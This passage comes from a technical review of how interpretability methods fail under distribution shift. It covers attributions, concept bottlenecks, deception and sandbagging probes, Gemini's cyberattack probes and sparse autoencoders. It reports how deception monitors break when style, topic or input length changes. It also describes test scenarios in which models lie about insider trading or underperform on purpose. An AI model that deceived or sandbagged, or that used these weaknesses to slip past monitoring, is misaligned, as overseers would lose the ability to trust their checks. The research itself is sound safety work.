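(E_x is the average over source inputs.) But a small drop doesn't by itself make an explanation good. A version of ROPE that used a single logistic regression dropped only 3% on the bail data, from 0.61 to 0.59, but it ended below LIME.

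The researchers also tested different shifts on artificial data with 2 to 10 features. When they changed the correlations between features, MUSE lost the most fidelity, LIME and SHAP lost nearly as much, and ROPE lost less than 10%. When they changed the means or variances instead, LIME and SHAP came much closer to ROPE. This fits the example with x₁ and x₂, since an explanation that uses the wrong feature does no harm while the features stay correlated. But the researchers assigned the labels at random, so the networks had no real pattern to learn, and the size of the losses may not carry over to useful models.

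Unlike accuracy, fidelity can be measured without correct answers, because it compares the explanation with the model. A hospital could therefore check an old explanation on its own patients before it knew their diagnoses.

### Blanked-out inputs

Fresh explanations avoid the problem of outdated summaries, but LIME and SHAP still need the network's output for inputs with features removed. Suppose every source patient has either both the shadow and the mark or neither. A second network could then use

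p = 0.1 + 0.4s + 0.2m + 0.2sm

and agree with the original network on every source patient. Its SHAP scores for a patient with both features would be 0.50 for the shadow and 0.30 for the mark, the reverse of the original's. The scores differ only because the networks respond differently to patients with one feature, and no such patient appeared in training.

The unfamiliar inputs are still worth testing here, because a new hospital may well have patients with a shadow and no mark. The grey square from the removal test isn't useful in this way. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object to common ways of blanking out words, such as replacing them with zero vectors or random tokens. Citing Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019), they argue that the change in output then reflects how the model extrapolates.

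Hooker's group proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). A researcher ranks the pixels of every image with an attribution method, replaces the top-ranked ones with an uninformative value in both the training and test images, and trains a new network on the modified images so that the replaced pixels are no longer unfamiliar to it. If accuracy falls further than when random pixels are removed, the method has found pixels that matter for the task.

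But ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose an attribution correctly identified the scanner mark as the only feature model A used. If a researcher removed the mark and retrained, the new network could use the stable feature and be just as accurate. ROAR would then count the correct attribution as a failure because accuracy didn't drop.

In *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) trained a second network alongside the classifier to estimate the classifier's error, and scored each feature by how much the estimate rose when they masked that feature. They report better explanations than existing methods under several shifts, including from one collection of handwritten digits to another. But they judged explanations by how much the classifier's output changed when they masked the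 top-ranked features, so the evaluation has the same weakness as the methods it compares.

### Correct predictions with unreliable heatmaps

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, asked whether heatmaps remain reliable when a classifier is applied in a new setting. They used TerraIncognita, which is also in the comparison of training methods above and contains about 11,000 photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. They produced the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, and measured their fidelity at familiar and new locations.

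| Training method | Familiar locations | New location |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.778 | 0.584 |
| GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 |

IRM had the smallest drop but the lowest fidelity in both settings. Li and colleagues conclude that IRM and GroupDRO did even worse than ordinary training, but in these figures GroupDRO did slightly better than ordinary training at the new location.

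They also show photographs in which the network classifies the animal correctly while the heatmap highlights tree branches. They treat this as a failure of the explanation because they expect the most useful features to be the same everywhere. But if the network did use the branches, the heatmap was faithful and the problem was in the network. The lower fidelity scores are better evidence that the explanations themselves got worse. However, these scores are averaged over correct and wrong predictions, so they don't show how often a correct prediction came with an unfaithful heatmap.

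Their remedy changes how the network is trained. It blends two images x and x′, which have the same correct answer but come from different locations, into τx + (1 − τ)x′, where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. It blends their heatmaps in the same proportion. Training then penalises any difference between the blended heatmap and the heatmap that the network produces for the blended image. A network could satisfy this condition by spreading the credit evenly over every pixel, so a second penalty favours heatmaps that mark only a few pixels.

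On TerraIncognita, accuracy at new locations rose from 46.1% to 53.0%. IRM had gained only 1.5 points there, so this 6.9-point gain is unusually large for a method of this kind. On VLCS, another collection from the earlier comparison, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.5%. The researchers also report more faithful explanations, but consistency between locations doesn't establish faithfulness, because a network could produce equally misleading heatmaps at all of them.

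### Attributions from the wrong model

A person may not notice when an attribution has gone wrong. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) computed attributions for small pictures of clothing, using a network trained on clothing and networks trained on other things, including handwritten digits. They compared the attributions by how similar they look as pictures and by the correlation between their rankings of the pixels. The table compares the clothing network with the digit network. In both columns, 1 means identical.

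| Method | Visual similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |

For the gradient methods, the pictures looked fairly similar even though the pixel rankings were unrelated. One likely reason is that the outline of a shoe is visible in the picture whichever network produced the scores. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, had a higher rank correlation, but this isn't a strength. In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with their untrained values, and the method's output hardly changed.

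They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Each participant saw photographs, predictions and attributions, and rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they would recommend selling the model. When the dogs belonged to breeds outside the training data, participants rejected the model because it predicted the wrong breeds, not because of the attributions.

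Participants had more trouble with a model that relied on the background. The attributions highlighted the background, and most participants said the highlighting was not where they had expected it, but some still recommended the model. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for this one. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. The researchers caution that participants may have relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like. A tester without that knowledge might pay more attention to the attributions, but would also be less able to say what they should highlight.

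None of these three studies tested a language model, so their figures don't indicate how much today's largest systems would lose.

### Models that predict named concepts first

A *concept bottleneck* makes the explanation part of the prediction. One network, g, takes an image x and scores concepts that people have named in advance. A second model, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of bird using 112 attributes such as wing colour. A user can correct a concept's score and see how the answer changes. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with a radiologist's values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade.

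To test the bird models under shift, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The three bottlenecks differ in whether the researchers trained f and g separately, one after the other, or together.

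| Model | Ordinary photographs: species | Shuffled backgrounds: species | Ordinary photographs: concepts | Shuffled backgrounds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Bottleneck, separate | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Bottleneck, in sequence | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |

The bottlenecks did worse than the standard network on ordinary photographs but clearly better when the backgrounds changed. The researchers attribute this to many species sharing each concept. Black wings appear against many backgrounds during training, so the background predicts wing colour less well than it predicts species. They add that the benefit depends on the concepts and the shift, and they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

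The bottlenecks still got nearly half of the birds wrong, and their concept scores had become less accurate too. An error of 0.07 means about eight wrong attributes per bird, compared with fewer than four on ordinary photographs. (The models in the two tests trained on different images, so the shift may not account for the whole difference.)

Errors in the concept scores affect the explanation as well as the answer. If g has learned to score "webbed feet" from water in the background, the explanation is still faithful about how the answer depends on that score, but the score doesn't measure webbed feet. Madsen and colleagues call an explanation causally faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a concept's score, and semantically faithful if the concept's name also describes what the score responds to. A bottleneck makes explanations causally faithful by design,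 but semantic faithfulness has to come from training and can fail in a new setting.

*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists three ways in which a bottleneck can fail in a new setting:

- The concept scores change, for example because a blurrier camera makes wing colour harder to see.
- The scores are right but occur in different proportions, and the model that turns them into an answer cannot cope. A region with many young birds in dull plumage might cause this.
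- The list lacks a concept that the new setting requires, so no way of combining the existing ones would work.

The advantage of bottlenecks looks less dependable in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), which tested them on telling water birds from land birds, using concepts that described both birds and backgrounds. The models used the background concepts as shortcuts. Retraining with only the bird concepts raised performance on the worst groups by about 0.13 for a simple linear bottleneck and by 0.06 to 0.10 for the paper's own design. Removing the weights of the background concepts without retraining improved performance on land birds over water, but performance on water birds collapsed, probably because the model had learned too little about the birds themselves. In this case, the researchers could read the concepts and see what to remove,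 but they still had to retrain the model.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared standard image classifiers to bottlenecks added after training. The bottlenecks did not consistently improve robustness to changes in the geometry and content of the images, but instead changed where the sensitivity appeared.

### An inherently interpretable language model

Madsen and colleagues, at Guide Labs, applied the idea to a language model with eight billion parameters, Steerling-8B. They used software to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. Before the model predicts a token, it splits its activation h into three parts:

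h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions that the model learned without names, and ε is the remainder. The score for each possible token is a linear function of h, so the contributions of the three parts add up exactly to the score. The researchers report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

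The model's training also partly solves the problem of blanked-out inputs. The model is trained to fill in random tokens that have been replaced with a mask, so it has already seen inputs with missing words. The researchers use this mask as the reference when they score input words with integrated gradients. They describe the path from mask to word as one the model was trained on, but that seems true only of its two ends, because each position in the training text held either a token or a mask, never a blend. In a new domain, the text around the mask might also differ from the training text.

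The exact sum also doesn't show that the model has identified the concepts well, because the remainder ε is defined as h − k − u, which makes the parts add up for any input. The researchers acknowledge that a large remainder would make the decomposition practically meaningless, and they train the model to rely less on the remainder. But their measure of how much the concepts contribute counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a high value doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could interpret.

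None of their four interpretability metrics tests a distribution shift. Three use held-out validation text, and the fourth has a language model judge whether the words that a concept promotes match the concept's name. The metrics improved as the researchers used more computation, but this is weak evidence about interpretability on text from a new domain.

A direct test would use documents from outside the training mixture to check whether the model still detected the right concepts and whether u and ε accounted for more of each prediction. People would have to check the concept labels for those documents, because the labelling software learned from a sample of the same mixture and would also be in a new setting.

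## Probes that read concepts from a model's activations

Most models have no concept bottleneck, but researchers can still look for a named concept in an ordinary model by training a probe on its activations. At each layer, a language model represents every token by a list of numbers, h. A *linear probe* turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability:

P(concept | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

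The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and b sets where along that direction the probability is 50%. To find w and b, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts, records the activations and minimises the probe's average error on those examples.

The language model's weights θ stay the same throughout. When a probe fails in a new setting, the model may still answer as well as before, with the error only in how the probe reads its activations.

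### How a probe learns surface cues

A probe's training error, like a network's, depends only on how well its output matches the labels. Suppose a researcher trains a deception probe on conversations in which liars usually deny something and honest people usually admit it. The activations contain a deception feature, which is +1 for a lie and −1 for the truth, and a denial feature, which is +3 for a denial and −3 for an admission. Each feature matches the label in 95% of examples. By the same calculation as for the scanner mark, the first training step gives the deception feature a weight of 0.45 and the denial feature 1.35.

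A truthful denial then scores −0.45 + 3 × 1.35 = 3.6, while a lie without a denial scores −3.6. Later steps change the weights, but the usual penalty on large weights also favours the denial feature, because a feature with large values needs only a small weight to affect the score. If most denials in the target setting are true, the probe will score honest text higher than lies, and its AUROC will fall below 0.5.

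Early probes for truth seem to have had a similar problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and how Levinstein and Herrmann later found that such probes failed on negated statements. Adding "not" to a sentence should reverse the output of a probe that detects truth. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the probes may have detected other features that correlated with truth in the training data.

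Probes for concepts unrelated to truth can also fail to generalize. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that estimate how well a writer knows a foreign language. Their performance dropped by 37.9% outside the training distribution, apparently because they had partly learned to detect the languages and topics of the texts.

### Deception probes on a new topic

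Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured what happens when a deception probe meets a new topic. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, and trained the probe on role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. After they removed the ambiguous responses, 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones remained. They averaged the activations over each response and then tested the probe on three other datasets:

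- **Insider Trading Report.** The model plays a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- **Insider Trading Confirm.** The model has already hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none.
- **Sandbagging.** A prompt tells the model to do badly on purpose at some tasks and behave normally on others.

The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on the first dataset, 0.874 on the second and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes trained on the target datasets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even though Yoo and Skapars restricted them to 100 directions computed from the role-play data. So the activations contained the necessary information, but the role-play probe gave weight to the wrong directions.

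This isn't very surprising, because each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers and there were only 231 role-play examples. With so many more numbers than examples, many different sets of probe weights will separate the source examples perfectly. This is the underspecification problem again, in a much smaller model.

The 100 directions are *principal components*. Component 1 is the direction along which the source activations vary most, component 2 is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. To find a small set of components that would transfer, Yoo and Skapars started with none and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUROC on labelled target examples, stopping when no addition gained more than 0.001. They used the target labels only to choose the components, and still fitted the probe's weights to the role-play data. On average the search chose between 8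 and 15 components. The resulting probes performed nearly as well on target examples not used in the search as probes trained on the target data.

| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
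| Trained on the target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search shows that a transferable probe exists, but it isn't a practical way to find one because it requires labels from the target setting. A developer with those labels could train a new probe on them instead.

Yoo and Skapars therefore looked for simpler rules for picking out the same components. Choosing the components with the most variation worked only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the original probe already did well. Choosing those the role-play probe weighted most heavily was no better than using all directions. Choosing those a target-trained probe weighted most heavily did worse than guessing on Sandbagging. One possible reason is that a component can separate lies from truth in both settings but with opposite signs, so a weight learned from role-play makes the score worse.

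Using a language model to choose components worked better. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. This method used no target data and closed the gap between the original probe and the search by 78% on Insider Trading Report and 25% on Sandbagging.

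Some of the descriptions are consistent with the original probe relying on surface cues. Its most heavily weighted component contrasted denials with admissions but depended heavily on an explicit "No", and GPT-5-mini rated it 3. For both harder datasets, the search chose a component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, which GPT-5-mini rated 6. But the search also chose, for both datasets, a component that seemed to contrast talk of medical leave with project updates. GPT-5-mini rated that one 3, and most people would have rejected it too based on its description.

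The experiments cover only one model and one source dataset. Yoo and Skapars read layer 15 because an earlier study had found that probes there transferred best, so the setup had already benefited from some knowledge of other domains. They also didn't run the removal test, which for a probe means removing a component from the activations while the model is running. The descriptions therefore show which texts go with a direction, but not whether the model uses that direction when it deceives.

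### One probe or several

Role-play, insider trading and sandbagging may involve different kinds of deception, which would limit how much better training on one of them could help a probe detect the others. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied this with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They put simple statements of fact after a prompt that told the model either to be honest or to deceive, and trained probes to tell the two prompts apart from the activations over the statement. Because the statement was the same in both cases, a probe couldn't use its wording, but it could use any difference the prompts caused in the activations, including differences unrelated to deception.

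The default prompts described an honest or a deceptive person in general terms. The researchers compared these prompts with differently worded ones and with others for 16 specific types of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and white lies. They tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompts | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 |
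| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best type-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the results on it. The best of 16 probes will usually look good partly by luck. To test whether luck explained the differences, they picked the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so the differences between probes are at least partly real.

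But a developer would have to choose a probe based on a description of the threat. The researchers created test data for each of the 16 types and checked whether the matching probe did best. It ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the default probe for 12. Choosing by description is therefore useful but far from reliable. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, also gave very similar scores, so the 16 names probably correspond to fewer directions.

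The default probe did worst on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as fact. Its AUROC there was 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Probes trained on the target data reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so even a well-matched probe trained on other data performed much worse.

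The errors give some idea of what the default probe had learned. It often flagged harmless fiction. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond to a conflict with the assigned role, even when the model tells the truth.

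Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found further evidence that such probes detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Kumar asked Gemma 3 models factual questions with prompts that told them to answer honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the examples where the prompt called for a false answer, the model answered correctly anyway. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 on examples where the model lied as instructed and 0.998 on those where it answered correctly despite the instruction. Such a probe may or may not help with a model that deceives on its own initiative.

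When Kumar applied this probe to MASK, its AUROC was 0.147. Reversing the probe's output would have raised this to 0.853, but a developer would have needed labels from MASK to know to do that. The same transfer gave 0.217 and 0.215 in two smaller models and 0.753 in a third, so a developer couldn't have predicted from model size whether the probe's output would need reversing.

### A change of style

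Kumar also kept the factual questions and changed only the style of the answers. Probes trained on plain answers had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new plain answers in all four sizes of Gemma 3. Kumar told the models to answer in one of eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child, a robot and a formal academic. The mean AUROC over the eight styles fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 and 0.609 for the middle two, and 0.485 for the largest. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more thoroughly, which overwrites the cues the probe relies on.

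Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data appeared to solve the problem. The largest model's probe now reached 0.983 on the other four styles, and Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse.

The figures support a weaker conclusion, because most of the recovery came with a change of layer. The original experiment used layer 27 of the model, and the new one used layer 34. On the same four styles, a probe trained only on plain answers scored 0.485 at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Training on varied styles then raised the score to 0.983. The styled examples may still have helped indirectly, since Kumar chose layer 34 during the training that included them. The two experiments may also differ in some other way. Kumar reports a change of layer only for the largest model, but in the four-billion-parameter model, the plain-answer probe's AUROC on the robotic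 style was 0.542 in one experiment and 0.993 in the other.

### More varied training data

The usual advice is to train probes on many kinds of data, but how much this helps depends on the concept, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). Checkervarty trained probes for three concepts, with four to six kinds of conversation for each: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. For following instructions, for example, one kind contrasted good replies with unjustified refusals, and another contrasted them with replies that contradicted a document the user had supplied.

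Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others. A second test compared a probe trained on every kind with a probe trained on every kind except the one it was tested on. The table gives median results for real conversations.

| Concept | AUROC from one kind to the others | Share of the improvement that remained without the tested kind |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.87 | 95% |
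| Harmful reply | 0.75 | 76% |
| Follows the instruction | 0.59 | 51% |

A probe for high-stakes situations needs little variety in its examples, because one kind mostly covers the rest, whereas a probe for following instructions needs examples of nearly every kind of failure it is supposed to catch. Each kind of failure is no harder to learn, since for all three concepts, 7 to 11 generated examples of a given kind were typically enough for half of the possible improvement on that kind.

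A developer can run the one-kind-to-the-others test before using a probe anywhere, since it requires only the training data. With conversations written by language models, the AUROCs were 0.98, 0.86 and 0.80, all higher than with real conversations. A developer who tested only on generated conversations would therefore overestimate how well the probes work, especially the instruction probe.

The largest effort of this kind is a dataset from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false. They designed most of the dataset to make surface cues of little use. They took a conversation in which the assistant had answered either honestly or deceptively, then added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?"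 and the reply "Yes" or "No". A "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so a probe can't classify the reply from the word alone. It can't rely on detecting the earlier lie either, because admitting that lie counts as honest. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length.

One test of the probes used software agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second task alongside their official one. AUROC in this new setting rose as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, and it had not levelled off at the largest size. The best probes reached 0.987.

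This result suggests that a broad deception probe may be possible, but it contradicts Natarajan and colleagues less than it seems to. Hollinsworth and colleagues used much larger models and defined their target more narrowly, as statements the model believes to be false. It is also unclear whether variety helped. All 28 families were present at every point on the curve, so the curve measures only the effect of adding more examples.

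### Longer inputs

A probe can also fail when the topic and style stay the same and the input simply gets longer. A linear probe gives one score per token, and someone has to decide how to combine, or *pool*, the scores. The most common choice is the mean:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens and xⱼ is the activation of token j. Suppose a request for help with a cyberattack takes up 50 tokens that score +4 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags an input when the mean is above zero. If the input has 200 tokens, the mean is (50 × 4 − 150)/200 = +0.25, and the probe flags it. If the same request sits in 100,000 tokens of ordinary code, the mean is (50 × 4 − 99,950)/100,000, or about −1, nearly the same as for harmless code alone. With these numbers, the probe misses the request in any input of 250 tokens or more.

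Taking the maximum instead of the mean keeps the signal, because the highest score is still +4 however long the input is. But it gives harmless inputs more chances to set off an alarm. Suppose each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above zero. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.2% for 200 tokens, 63% for 100,000 and over 99.9% for 900,000.

Google DeepMind ran into both problems while developing probes to detect when someone asks its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Probes suit this task because the model computes the activations anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short inputs and tested them on very long ones, which they made by combining short requests with public code. The harmless long inputs averaged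 over 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum of short windows (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

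The mean probe caught most attacks in short inputs but missed nearly all of those in long ones. The running-average probe is trained the same way but combines the token scores differently when it is used. Instead of averaging over the whole input, it keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and takes the highest value that average reaches. This reduced the misses to 1.73%, so the token scores must have contained the signal, and the mean probe missed the attacks because it averaged those scores over the whole input.

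An *attention probe* learns to give some tokens more weight in the average. This helps with short inputs, but in long enough inputs the ordinary tokens still outweigh the relevant ones. If each relevant token in the example counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the weighted mean is about +3.9 for 200 tokens and −0.8 for 100,000.

The probe that missed no long attacks also flagged 82.14% of harmless inputs. It had 20 *heads*, each with its own set of weights, and added up the highest token score from each head. A similar probe with the default number of heads flagged 7.76% of harmless inputs, possibly because fewer heads leave fewer chances for a stray token to raise the total.

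Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that builds on work by McKenzie and colleagues. Their probe computes an attention-weighted mean over every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. In the example, with equal weights, a window inside the attack request averages +4. A window with one token that scores +4 and nine that score −1 averages −0.5, so the probe does not flag it. The probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless inputs.

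An attention probe trained on long inputs did slightly better on both counts, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. A developer who wants to try many designs may not be able to afford this for each one.

These figures are error rates at fixed cut-offs that the researchers chose using short inputs. As with the sepsis model, a cut-off that suits the source setting may be wrong in the target setting. A higher cut-off might lower the 82.14% figure, but the probe would then miss some attacks, and the table doesn't show the size of either effect. The researchers also chose their preferred probe after comparing test results, which may make its figures slightly optimistic.

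A false-alarm rate of 1.23% is also a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one long input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million such inputs, the probe would catch 97 of the 100 attacks and flag about 12,300 harmless inputs, so less than 1% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues propose using the probe for clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a language model, which is more expensive to run.

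The mean doesn't always get worse with length, because the relevant tokens may be spread throughout the text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared ways of detecting false claims in long answers. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, the mean's AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.728 when the limit on answers rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, although the maximum's lead over the mean also grew, from 8.1 to 12.1 points. A longer answer can contain more false claims, whereas the long inputs in Google's test contained one attack request and a lot of unrelated code.

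Taking the maximum can also hurt performance if the probe wasn't trained to score every token. Some researchers train a probe only on the activation at the last token of each text, where the model has processed everything before it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), such a probe did worse in all six comparisons when it scored every token and kept the maximum, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. The kind of text hadn't changed, but the earlier tokens were a new setting for the probe. The comparison didn't include probes trained on all the tokens, which might have done better.

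## Sparse dictionaries of features under new inputs

A probe can only detect a concept that someone has already labelled. A sparse dictionary doesn't need labels, but it is also trained on a particular body of text, so it may describe activations badly when the model processes different text.

### How a dictionary decomposes activations

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) has two parts. An encoder turns an activation h, a list of d numbers, into a much longer list z of feature activations, most of which are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from them:

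ĥ = Wz + b

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, set out, training commonly minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty Ω that discourages the use of many features:

E[‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)]

Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) by using the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, or only the third with strength 5. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, the second solution has the smaller penalty (5λ instead of 7λ). If the third feature is active mainly on legal text, a researcher might name it "legal text". Another common design, the Top-K SAE, keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations and sets the rest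 to zero.

A *transcoder* uses the same reconstruction formula as an SAE, but it approximates one step of the model's computation rather than describing what the activations contain. Its encoder takes the input to a component of the model, usually an MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and its decoder approximates that component's output.

Neither kind of training rewards a dictionary for including a direction that the source activations don't use. Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the third is always zero on the source text. A dictionary with no direction for the third number can rebuild every source activation perfectly. But it would rebuild the target activation (3, 4, 2) as (3, 4, 0), even if the model's answer depended on the missing 2.

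A dictionary can reconstruct its inputs well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

### The faithfulness gap

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation of what goes wrong in a new setting. For each setting, they compute the matrix M = E[hhᵀ], whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which activations have the most energy (average squared size). These are similar to the principal components in the deception-probe experiments, but are computed without first subtracting the mean. The first r eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix U and span the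 *active subspace*. The projector Π = UUᵀ keeps the part of an activation in this subspace and discards the rest.

The dictionary gets a subspace of the same size, spanned by the r main directions of W (its leading singular vectors). The *faithfulness gap* is the distance between the dictionary's projector and the target setting's:

Δ = ‖Π_target − Π_dict‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Despite its name, the gap measures only the angle between two subspaces, and calculating it does not require checking how the model uses any feature.

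In a two-dimensional example, target activations average zero, with variance 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, and each subspace is one-dimensional. The target's active direction is horizontal and the dictionary's is 30 degrees off, so the squared gap is 2 sin² 30° = 0.5. Projecting onto the horizontal axis loses the vertical energy, which is 1, the least that any single direction can lose. Projecting onto the dictionary's direction loses 9 sin² 30° + 1 cos² 30° = 2.25 + 0.75 = 3. The misalignment therefore increases the lost energy by 2.

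Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits how far the active subspace can turn when the activation statistics change:

‖Π_target − Π_source‖ ≤ (2/γ_source) ‖M_target − M_source‖

Here γ_source is the difference between the r-th and (r + 1)-th eigenvalues of M_source. Suppose the source activations in the example had the same two variances but lay along the dictionary's direction. The right-hand side would then be 1.41, twice the actual gap of 0.71. The bound doesn't imply that a large change in M opens a gap. If every activation doubled in size, M would quadruple but the active subspace would not change.

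The second bound relates the gap to the excess loss, which is the energy that the dictionary's subspace loses beyond the unavoidable amount:

(γ_target/2) Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ²

λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_target. In two dimensions both sides equal (8/2) × 0.5 = 2, exactly the excess loss in the example. In a real model they can be very far apart. If the largest eigenvalue were 1,000, the smallest 0, and the two on either side of the cut-off 1.1 and 1.0, the same gap could cost anything from 0.05Δ² to 500Δ². The researchers call controlling the gap equivalent to controlling the excess loss, which is true only in this loose sense.

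The simplified dictionary in the proof has only one direction, so it can't represent anything at right angles to it. But the dictionaries in the main experiments have 32 times as many directions as the activations have dimensions, so they can probably represent every direction to some extent. The r main directions leave out some of what these larger dictionaries can represent.

The table gives the gap for two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, with r = 64. The dictionaries were trained on general text, OpenWebText for GPT-2 and the Pile for Pythia. The target texts were web pages published after each model's training cut-off, financial filings, and prompts designed to induce hallucinations. The largest possible gap is 11.3. The last column gives the typical gap between two randomly chosen subspaces, which follows from the number of dimensions.

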